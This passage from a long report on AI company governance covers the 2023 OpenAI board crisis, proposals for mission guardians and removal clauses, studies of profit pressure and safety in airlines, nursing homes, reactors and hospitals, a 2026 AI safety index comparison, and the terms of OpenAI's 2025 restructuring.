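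Murati's testimony supported part of this. She complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, Khaleej Times, 2026). She also said he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). Asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I believe so" (*Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Bloomberg Government).

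By their own account, then, the directors acted because they had concluded that they couldn't supervise a company whose chief executive they didn't believe, not because they wanted to stop a particular dangerous product. This still concerns safety, because guardians who get false information about safety reviews don't know when to use their powers. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no nonprofit board should accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and lies about it, even if the model proves safe. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming their version of events was true.

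Sutskever's deposition raises doubts about how carefully the board checked its evidence. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo only to the outside directors because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them, and he used a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. The memo covered the dispute about the safety review, but Sutskever hadn't asked the lawyer concerned for his account. He admitted he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

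Sutskever now thinks the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. But The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the court in May 2026 he had spent about a year collecting evidence. His statements suggest that he had spent a long time on the case against Altman, while the board had done little to prepare for the days after it fired Altman.

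Altman has described the outcome much as his critics do. In a podcast interview that Musk's lawyers raised at the trial, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, he clarified that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board, California Insider reported. That is legally correct. The directors kept their powers, but within five days they were using them as the staff and Microsoft wanted.

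### Why the board lost

The crisis has at least three explanations. Fried and Reiter think the guardians overreached. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts more weight on the superstakeholders, in this case the staff and Microsoft. A simpler explanation is that the board handled the firing badly and never told people why it did it. These explanations lead to different predictions about a better-prepared board that tried the same thing.

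| Explanation | Evidence for it | What better preparation would change |
|---|---|---|
| The guardians overreached | Directors with little or no money at stake put the whole company at risk | The board might win, with more harm to investors |
| Staff equity and Microsoft's money beat the law | Staff were waiting to sell shares, and Microsoft offered them all jobs | Little, unless the board first changed how staff were paid or found another supplier |
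| The board failed to explain itself | Its statement gave no examples, and its interim chief executive turned against it | The board might keep enough staff to replace Altman for good |

Whatever his motive, Sutskever's conduct counts against the view that a better explanation would have been enough. He knew the board's reasons, having written the case against Altman himself, and he still signed the letter. Fortune reported that he testified he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. He also said in his deposition that he wasn't worried about losing his shares, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth at the time. Arise News reported that his stake had reached about $7 billion by the time of the trial.

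Murati had also seen much of the evidence, since she had supplied it. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on her remarks at a conference in June 2026, says she thought OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman hadn't returned. But her role also suggests that preparation could have helped. The same report quotes testimony from Toner that Murati was watching which way the wind blew without realizing that she was the wind. If the directors had secured her support before the call, staff would have seen the executive they already worked for backing the decision, and might have been slower to conclude that everyone was about to leave.

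The superstakeholder explanation fits the evidence best because it shows why the company could so easily have lost its staff. They had valuable shares to protect, and Microsoft could offer them jobs and computers. The board's poor preparation probably made a difficult fight hopeless. A better-prepared board might have briefed Microsoft, checked its evidence with the people involved, named a successor committed to staying and published a few examples of what Altman had done. The company might then have kept perhaps half its staff, which could have been enough to continue. Even so, it would have depended on Microsoft's computers from the first day.

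Overreach explains less of what happened. Boards of ordinary companies also fire chief executives they don't trust. Fried and Reiter reply that directors who answered to investors would probably not have let the crisis get so far. They may be right, since such directors would have had a strong reason to keep a chief executive who was making the company so valuable. Keeping him would have spared the investors a frightening week, but it would not have shown whether he was misleading the board about safety.

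### Testing the thesis

Two companies are too few to estimate how often guardians backfire. Ben & Jerry's board worked without a public crisis for about 21 years, and OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a business with investors for about four years before its 2023 crisis. Two crises in those 25 combined years would be a rate of 8% a year, which would give a company about a 43% chance of getting through a decade without one. But even if the true rate were only 2%, at least two crises would occur in 25 years about 9% of the time. The record therefore fits both guardians who usually behave sensibly and guardians who are likely to cause a disaster eventually.

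Crises also look rarer if the sample includes smaller companies such as Cafédirect and Triodos. Fried and Reiter would probably exclude these companies because their missions conflict less sharply with profit, but limiting the sample to sharp conflicts selects companies where a crisis is more likely.

The two cases also differ in how clearly the directors were acting within their mandate. Fried and Reiter argue that Ben & Jerry's directors had exceeded theirs, because the contract protected the company's historical mission and the charter called it nonpartisan. The directors replied that the decision fell within their responsibility for the social mission. OpenAI's directors were plainly within their mandate when they judged the chief executive's honesty, which is an ordinary part of a board's job. A more precise contract might have prevented the dispute at Ben & Jerry's, but it would not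 have helped at OpenAI.

OpenAI's investors also came out of the crisis well. They might have lost everything, and Fried and Reiter say that the guardians "endangered or harmed" investors across the two cases. But three months later the company was worth nearly three times as much as it had been a year before, and any lasting damage was to the mission.

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe, because Altman stayed while most of the guardians and several safety-minded leaders left. Sutskever and Murati each later founded an AI company, and neither company has mission guardians. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for very advanced AI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024, and she left.

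It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Murati stayed for almost a year after helping to restore Altman, so the firing can't have been her only reason for leaving. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone before the crisis and might not have stayed long under him in any case. Toner's position was already insecure. She had published an article in October 2023 that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. The firing probably made these departures faster and more complete, but the directors may already have been losing influence.

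Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers, but he doesn't say which side hired him. Readers can check most of the facts about Ben & Jerry's in court filings from both sides, so the disclosure matters more for the paper's judgments, such as its suggestion that the directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. The paper accepts that guardians might work well indefinitely at some companies, and it takes no position on whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors can't remove. Fried told Gioino that he wasn't accusing OpenAI's former directors of doing "the wrong thing", only of getting the opposite of what they wanted.

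### The case for a removal clause

Fried and Reiter expect companies that install guardians in future to let a large majority of stockholders dismiss them. They argue for this removal clause more as a threat than as a power to be used, because guardians who know they can be removed will hesitate to do something that nearly all stockholders consider unreasonable. Guardians can still push the company toward its mission, but they have to keep the support of some stockholders.

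The size of the majority needed to dismiss the guardians determines how much freedom they have. If dismissal requires 75% of the votes, stockholders with just over 25% can protect the guardians. If it requires 90%, just over 10% is enough. A company could therefore give its guardians a good deal of security if founders or others who cared about the mission kept a large enough block of votes.

But a clause probably wouldn't have helped in either crisis. Unilever was Ben & Jerry's only shareholder, so it would have met any threshold by itself and could have dismissed the directors whenever it liked. The founders' directors had wanted guardians because they didn't trust Unilever with that power. At OpenAI, the staff, Microsoft and the other investors got rid of most of the board within five days without a clause. A formal vote might have been more orderly and less frightening for investors,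 but Altman would still have returned.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the clause has a drawback. The easier guardians are to dismiss, the more likely they are to do too little, which is what most critics feared in the first place. Fried and Reiter think investors would rarely remove guardians when humanity was really in danger, because investors either wouldn't strongly object to caution then or would fear public criticism and government action if they did.

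That seems too optimistic when most of the harm would fall on people other than the investors. In the earlier example, a company worth $300 billion could earn $5 billion by releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing a $3 trillion disaster. Its investors would expect a net gain of $2 billion, so they would have a financial reason to vote the guardians out even if they accepted everything the guardians said about the danger. Many investors would also put the chance of disaster below 1%.

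Investors would have a better reason to listen if the disaster would kill them too, but they would have to believe in it before it happened. The guardians might also never oppose a release, because if they expect to lose a vote, they can approve it and keep their positions. Outsiders would then see only a clause that nobody has used.

The alternative is to trust guardians whom nobody can dismiss, perhaps for decades, without knowing who will succeed them. Unilever placed that trust in 2000 in directors who had served quietly on the board of a public company. Fried doubts that many others will do the same. He told Gioino that someone might copy Anthropic's version, which has a removal clause, if it works for 10 or 15 years, but "otherwise I don't see it".

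## Does profit pressure lower safety? Evidence from other industries and across AI companies

Mission guardians are worth the trouble they can cause only if a company's owners would otherwise neglect safety. Economists have studied whether profit pressure lowers safety in industries that record their accidents: airlines, nuclear power, ordinary workplaces, nursing homes and hospitals. Their results conflict, partly because "profit pressure" can mean several things. An airline may be losing money, a listed company may be a cent short of its earnings forecast, and a nursing home may have a new owner who plans to sell it within a few years. Among the studies below, only one of the two on hospitals tests what happens when an organization gives up nonprofit status.

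### Airlines short of profit

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether a poor financial year led to more accidents the next year. She used the previous year's profits because an accident can itself reduce an airline's profits. She also controlled for flight length, each airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over the period.

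An airline with an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. Operating margin is profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue. For an airline with the average accident record of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

Some managers may be good at both making money and maintaining planes, which could explain the link between profit and safety. To test this, Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, and the link became stronger. It came mainly from the smaller airlines, where it was two to three times as strong as in the whole group. She found no clear effect at the largest airlines, possibly because they can raise money more easily or because the federal regulator holds them to a tighter standard.

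Accidents are so rare that the main estimate is uncertain even with 30 years of data, and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. The difference between small and large airlines in the accident data could also be due to chance. The difference is much clearer in reports of less serious incidents, but airlines have some discretion over what they report. The study compares only commercial airlines, so it is evidence that a company short of money becomes less safe, but it doesn't show whether a nonprofit would run a safer airline.

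### Companies close to a target

A prosperous company can also be under pressure if it has promised the stock market a particular profit. eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed analysts' forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts affects worker injuries. Companies that exactly meet or barely beat a forecast have often strained to do so. The study compares injuries at these companies with injuries at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. It uses records that workplaces reported to the US workplace safety agency between 2002 and 2011, covering 868 companies.

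Companies that just met their earnings forecasts had injury rates about 12% higher than other companies, according to Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Employees at the companies that just met their forecasts were producing more, and those companies had cut spending in areas that can include training and supervision.

The gap was smaller in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raise a company's compensation costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. So financial pressure seems to harm safety less when an injury costs the company more.

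The main weakness is that a rush of orders could both help a company meet its forecast and exhaust its workers, without anyone compromising safety to please investors. That explanation doesn't easily account for the smaller gap in states with higher compensation costs. Employers also report their own injuries, and a company that exaggerates its earnings to meet a forecast may underreport injuries too, in which case the true gap would be larger.

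In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% that an airline's performance departed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. This fits Caskey and Ozel's findings better than Rose's, which would suggest that the worst-performing airlines are the most dangerous. Managers may be most tempted to cut safety spending when doing so would let them meet their profit target.

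### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied what happened to patients when these firms bought American nursing homes in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), using records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. According to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021), the data ran from 2000 to 2017 and included many other for-profit homes, so the researchers could compare private equity with ordinary for-profit owners.

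The homes took in healthier patients after private equity firms bought them, which would make their death rates look better even if care had become worse. The researchers corrected for this using the distance between patients and the nearest homes of each ownership type. Families tend to choose a nearby home, and how ill a person is has little to do with which type is closest. With this correction, private equity ownership raised the number of deaths by 11%. Staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

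The first version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase in mortality, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. The corrected figure applies to patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance, and may not hold for others. The published version calls the effects of private equity "nuanced" and says the harm falls on a subset of patients.

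Both the old and new owners of the nursing homes wanted profit. The biggest change was in how much money the homes owed. According to figures from the first version quoted by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a campaign group, interest payments rose by about 325% after a purchase, lease payments rose by 75% and cash on hand fell by 38%. Profit margins in the business are only 1% or 2% a year, according to Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*, so a home with larger bills has little to cut except care.

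### Reactors, buyouts and hospitals

Other studies found no harm from a stronger profit motive, and some found an improvement. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman studied what happened after utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had mostly sold electricity at prices regulators set to cover their costs. The buyers had to earn their revenue in the market, so they gained more from each dollar they saved.

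Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse on measures such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation, and on some measures it got better. The sold reactors also produced more electricity. But no American reactor melted down in those years, so she could count only fairly small events. A rise in the chance of a meltdown from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000 a year would not have appeared in her data.

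Private equity has a better safety record with factory and warehouse workers than with nursing-home patients. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell by more than a tenth after private equity firms bought companies listed on the American stock market, and stayed lower. The companies also cut staff, but the study found no sign that the decline came from moving dangerous jobs elsewhere or reporting a smaller share of injuries. It did find some evidence that leaving the stock market helped, because managers no longer had to satisfy stock-market investors every quarter. However, private equity firms choose which companies to buy, so some of these companies might have become safer anyway.

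The closest studied parallel to a nonprofit AI developer becoming for-profit is hospitals that converted to for-profit status. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014, *JAMA*) compared 237 American hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, while their Medicare patients' death rates and the study's measures of care quality changed no differently from those at the other hospitals.

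This is good evidence that for-profit status doesn't quickly make a hospital dangerous. It is weaker evidence about slower changes, because the researchers followed the hospitals for only a few years. Struggling hospitals are also more likely to convert, and new money may have made up for any loss of dedication. Nonprofit hospitals compete for the same patients and bill the same insurers as for-profit ones, so many may already have behaved like businesses.

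Newer research suggests that deaths may be too crude a measure of safety. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), also in *JAMA*, compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar ones. Complications that patients pick up in hospital, mainly falls and infections, rose by about 25% relative to the other hospitals, but deaths within 30 days did not. Private equity ownership is also different from for-profit status in general, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier study.

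### What might explain the difference

Good maintenance serves both safety and profit at a nuclear plant, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales for each day of an unplanned shutdown. A nursing home, by contrast, saves on wages every day it employs too few nurses, and its patients' families can't easily tell whether a death was avoidable. Federal inspectors also work at each nuclear plant all year, whereas inspectors visit a nursing home about once a year.

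| Setting | What happened to safety | Does a failure cost the owner money quickly? | Is an inspector nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors sold to power companies | No worse, and better on some measures | Yes, because a stopped reactor earns nothing | Yes, at the plant |
| Listed companies after buyouts | Fewer injuries | Partly, through compensation and lost work | Seldom |
| Companies that just met forecasts | About 12% more injuries | Partly, and the effect was weaker where injuries cost more | Seldom |
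| Less profitable airlines | More accidents, mainly at smaller airlines | Yes, through repairs, claims and lost passengers | Often |
| Nursing homes after buyouts | 11% more deaths | Seldom | About once a year |
| Hospitals that became for-profit | No change in deaths | Partly, through lawsuits and reputation | Occasionally |

The table mostly fits the idea that profit does least harm where a failure is expensive and somebody is watching. But less profitable airlines had more crashes, even though a crash is ruinously expensive for an airline. Shortage of money may explain that, since an airline that can't afford maintenance this year may skip it even if it would save money later. Shortage of money can't explain everything, though, because private equity firms usually load companies with debt, and injuries fell at the listed companies they bought.

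With six settings and several possible explanations, one can nearly always find a pattern afterwards. Comparisons within a single study are more convincing because more of the other circumstances are alike. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where injuries cost companies more. This supports the argument that outside pressure can keep a company careful, but it also supports the pessimists, because the pressure reduced the harm without removing it.

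### Which conditions hold for an AI developer

An AI developer's income doesn't depend on safety in the way a reactor's does. If a new model behaves dangerously in a test, the company can keep selling its existing models while it investigates, but a government can stop sales. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a model called Fable 5 within days of its release. The department cited national security rather than an accident, but the order showed every developer that officials can quickly cut off the income from a model they consider too dangerous.

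Unlike nuclear plants, AI developers have no resident inspectors from a regulator. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of the outsiders who test their models. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been using one model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. That delay would be a serious gap if the danger came from the model's use inside the company. An Illinois law, SB 315, will introduce independent audits, which could help if the auditors can see more than documents.

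Customers can't easily tell how safe an AI model is, so they are more like the families of nursing-home patients than like airline passengers, who hear about crashes.

It is less clear whether AI developers are short of money. Lévesque cites a filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, a margin of about -4%. That margin would have been a concern for the airlines Rose studied. But a small airline in trouble had few sources of funding, while investors have competed to fund the leading AI companies. The companies in Caskey and Ozel's study may be a better comparison. Anthropic has filed to list its shares, and managers of listed companies are under pressure to meet analysts' earnings forecasts. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has faced this pressure for two decades.

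On most of these points, an AI developer looks more like the settings where profit pressure did harm than like a nuclear plant. But the comparison is limited because these studies all cover harm that happens often enough to be counted. They can't show how owners treat a disaster that has never happened and would cost far more than the company is worth. Owners have even less financial reason to be cautious about such a disaster.

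### Comparing the AI companies themselves

Lévesque's report, which the AI Now Institute published in November 2026, directly compares AI companies that have different legal forms. She describes the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, then checks what each company had done against what it had promised. OpenAI has changed its form twice, so it can also be compared with its earlier self. She concludes from these comparisons that the companies put financial interest first whatever their legal form.

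Lévesque (2026) adds in an advance summary, *Coming Soon*, that listing on the stock market will weaken the incentive to put the mission first. It will also give outsiders new ways to apply pressure, since shareholders can campaign and securities law requires listed companies to disclose more. Caskey and Ozel's results and the findings on buyouts support the first prediction.

A comparison of three companies can show that a special structure isn't enough to protect a mission, because one clear failure would prove it. But to show that the structure makes no difference, Lévesque would need to know what Anthropic would have done as an ordinary company, and Google DeepMind isn't a reliable guide to that.

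Her claim that the companies always settle conflicts in favor of money also has at least one exception. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract in early 2026 rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The public refusal came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the episode may be better evidence about him than about the company's trust.

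The Future of Life Institute's index covers more companies. In its July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Scores use the American grade scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

| Company | Mission guardians? | Overall score | Grade for governance | Answered the institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
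| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 (C+) | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 (C) | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | 2.01 (C) | C- | Yes |
| Meta | No | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 (D-) | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 (D-) | D- | No |
| xAI | No | 0.65 (F) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 (F) | F | No |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 (F) | F | No |

The two companies with mission guardians, Anthropic and OpenAI, rank first and second, and their scores average 2.47, against 0.93 for the other seven. But Google DeepMind's score is closer to OpenAI's than OpenAI's is to Anthropic's, and scores among the seven range from 0.33 to 2.01. A foundation or trust can't explain the gap between Google DeepMind and Mistral, because neither company has one.

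Part of the lead also comes from the scoring method. A company's legal structure is one of the governance indicators, so an unusual structure can itself raise the score used to measure its effects. Without governance, the letter grades for the other five areas average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind nearly disappears.

Unlike the studies of airlines and hospitals, the index grades what companies do and publish. It relies mostly on public evidence, and the institute says it can't verify companies' claims independently. A secretive company may therefore get a low grade even if its precautions are sound. The five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest scores, which could mean that careful companies are more open or merely that open companies get better grades. The Future of Life Institute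 (2026) also intends the index to put pressure on companies through their reputations, which gives them a reason to improve whatever it grades.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, a finding that depends less on the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have mission guardians. If guardians protected costly promises well, these two companies should have kept theirs when the others didn't. Guardians may still have softened the changes or prevented worse ones, but the outcome looks much the same in all four companies.

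### xAI's change of form

xAI might seem to offer a cleaner test, because it dropped its public-benefit status in May 2024 and kept the same founder. The Future of Life Institute (2026) records that the purpose it gave up was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", and that xAI went on describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation until at least May 2025.

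xAI then fell from fourth place in the index in late 2025 to seventh in July 2026, and from a D to an F. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It would be easy to blame the change of form, but xAI had already been an ordinary company for more than a year when it came fourth. It also left the institute's survey unanswered for the first time in 2026, which probably cost it something.

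The status can't have constrained xAI much while it lasted. Enforcing its purpose would have taken a shareholder lawsuit, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups*. Investors in Musk's company were unlikely to sue him for neglecting society. The case therefore shows how little a company may lose by dropping a purpose that hardly anyone can enforce. It provides almost no evidence about guardians who can dismiss a board, because xAI had no such guardians.

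### Legal form or founders

Chance alone doesn't explain the ranking very well. If grades had nothing to do with mission guardians, the two companies that have them would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places out of nine. Among the five American companies, the chance would be 1 in 10.

The harder problem is that the same people chose the structure and ran the company. Fan and Nguyen report that worries about AI safety motivated the corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Founders who worry about safety will probably also hire safety researchers, publish their test results and support regulation, whatever their charter says. With the same founders, Anthropic might have come first in the index even as an ordinary company. xAI's failing grade suggests that stated worries are not enough either, so a comparison would need to measure how much founders cared as well as what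 they said.

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the late 2025 and July 2026 editions, while Google DeepMind's stayed at C. The drop is weak evidence that OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring lowered safety, because both editions came after it and the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between them. OpenAI also released more powerful models in those months, which are harder to make safe.

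Rose had 726 yearly airline records, covering nearly 1,000 accidents, and her main result was still uncertain. Five years of data on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would provide 15 such records. Adding more companies would help only if researchers could compare their failures. Airlines must report serious accidents, and the number of flights they make is public. For a similar comparison, AI developers would have to report dangerous incidents under a common definition, along with some measure of how much people use their models.

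Records of close calls would be even more useful. They would show what the safety staff advised, what the company did, and how much money was at stake. If a company with guardians followed such advice when it cost $500 million, while similar companies ignored it, that would be strong evidence for the structure. Companies already have these records but have little reason to publish them.

Researchers also need cases where a company's governance structure changes and its people stay, or the reverse, as when a founder retires. If Anthropic remained as careful under a chief executive who hadn't founded it, that would count in favor of the trust, especially if developers without guardians became less careful after similar changes.

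A new law could be a better test, because it would change companies whether or not their founders wanted it. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. If Delaware adopted such a rule and Nevada didn't, researchers could compare companies in the two states before and after the rule took effect, much as Hausman compared reactors. They would have to watch for companies that moved to Nevada to avoid the rule.

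## Does nonprofit control survive the need for capital? OpenAI's restructuring and its enforcement

OpenAI has changed its structure twice under pressure to raise money, and Altman ran the company before and after the 2025 change. The nonprofit still appoints the directors of the business, but it has given up its claim on the largest profits, along with most of its direct control over decisions that don't concern safety.

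### From donations to capped profits

Latsonas recounts that OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created it, ruled out private gain and "irrevocably dedicated" its property to research on safe AI. Donors funded OpenAI, with $38 million coming from Musk, but by 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars.

Under the capped-profit structure that followed, the nonprofit kept full control of the business and a claim on all profits above the investors' caps. It also kept the right to govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, that OpenAI built. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it.

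Suppose an investor put in $1 billion with a cap of 100 times, the highest that OpenAI offered:

| Total earned by the $1 billion stake | Investor receives, with the cap | Nonprofit receives, with the cap | Investor receives, without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | Nothing | $100 billion |
| $300 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion |

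The cap cost this investor nothing unless OpenAI grew enormously. At the company's October 2025 value of $500 billion, $1 billion bought 0.2% of it, and the company would have had to grow to $50 trillion before that share was worth $100 billion. Microsoft, which invested earlier, had put in $13.8 billion and held a stake worth about $135 billion, nearly ten times as much. Outsiders can't tell how close Microsoft was to its own cap, because OpenAI hasn't published each investor's cap.

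Even a remote chance of such success could be worth a lot to the nonprofit. If the $1 billion stake had a 2% chance of earning $300 billion, the nonprofit's claim on the top $200 billion would be worth $4 billion on average, four times what the investor paid.

### The investors' deadlines

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became, within two years, a more traditional for-profit company whose shares had no cap on profits. Lenders can demand repayment, which stockholders normally can't, so missing the deadline would have left OpenAI owing billions that it had raised to spend.

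Under the plan OpenAI announced that December, a public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority stockholder. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI argued that it "must" restructure, partly because this would leave the nonprofit better funded.

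Delaying the restructuring became more expensive in March 2025, when the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. The investment would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

The attorneys general pushed the other way. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024, and in April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta of California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the company still went ahead with removing the profit caps. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. On 15 May, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025),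 OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

When the deal closed on 28 October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the new company, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, compares what the nonprofit had at each stage:

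| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Full, including management | A minority stockholder's vote | Appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| When profit and mission conflict | Mission comes first | Directors balance them at best | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| Share of profits | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows tenfold |
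| AGI | The nonprofit governs it | No special role | No special role |

OpenAI thus raised the money without ending nonprofit control, a step it had presented as necessary in its December plan. The investors stayed after the May reversal, and by June 2026 the company's valuation had reached $852 billion. The investors evidently cared more about uncapped shares than about who appointed the directors. They may also have accepted the nonprofit's remaining powers because they didn't expect it to use them in ways that would cost them much.

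### What the restructuring agreements require

The restructuring agreements are the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed just before the deal, and a shorter list of commitments that Delaware published.

The Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares, Class N. As long as the Foundation holds them, only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. This separates control from ownership, so Gioino is mistaken in writing that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control" when it gave up 74% of the ordinary shares.

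The Foundation's power to dismiss directors is less secure. The California agreement gives it "sole" power only over appointments, and Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove a director. Stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. Microsoft could then block the removal by voting with the Foundation. Investors are therefore unlikely to capture the board this way, but they could remove a director if nearly all of them agreed.

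The Foundation could lose control more simply by parting with its Class N shares, a decision the California agreement leaves to the Foundation's own board.

On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual PBC duty to balance the two. Suppose that delaying a model for more tests would cost $2 billion in profit. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore it. They could still approve the release on the grounds that the model would speed up medical research, which would also benefit humanity.

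Neither agreement defines "safety and security". Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly extending to other areas where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. A director who wanted to consider profit could also argue that a decision was about product design or military sales, so the rule didn't apply.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the nonprofit's board, can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. But OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution, which contain the details. Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking for both documents almost a year after the deal.

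The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors receive. When the deal closed, he was the only director of the nonprofit who wasn't also a director of the company. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second such director.

OpenAI's agreements require only one or two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so even with two, most of the people who decide whether to dismiss that board will be members of it. Danish foundation-owned companies did best when they shared one or two directors with their foundation. The remedy for divided loyalty is a yearly training session on directors' duties to each board, given by outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer.

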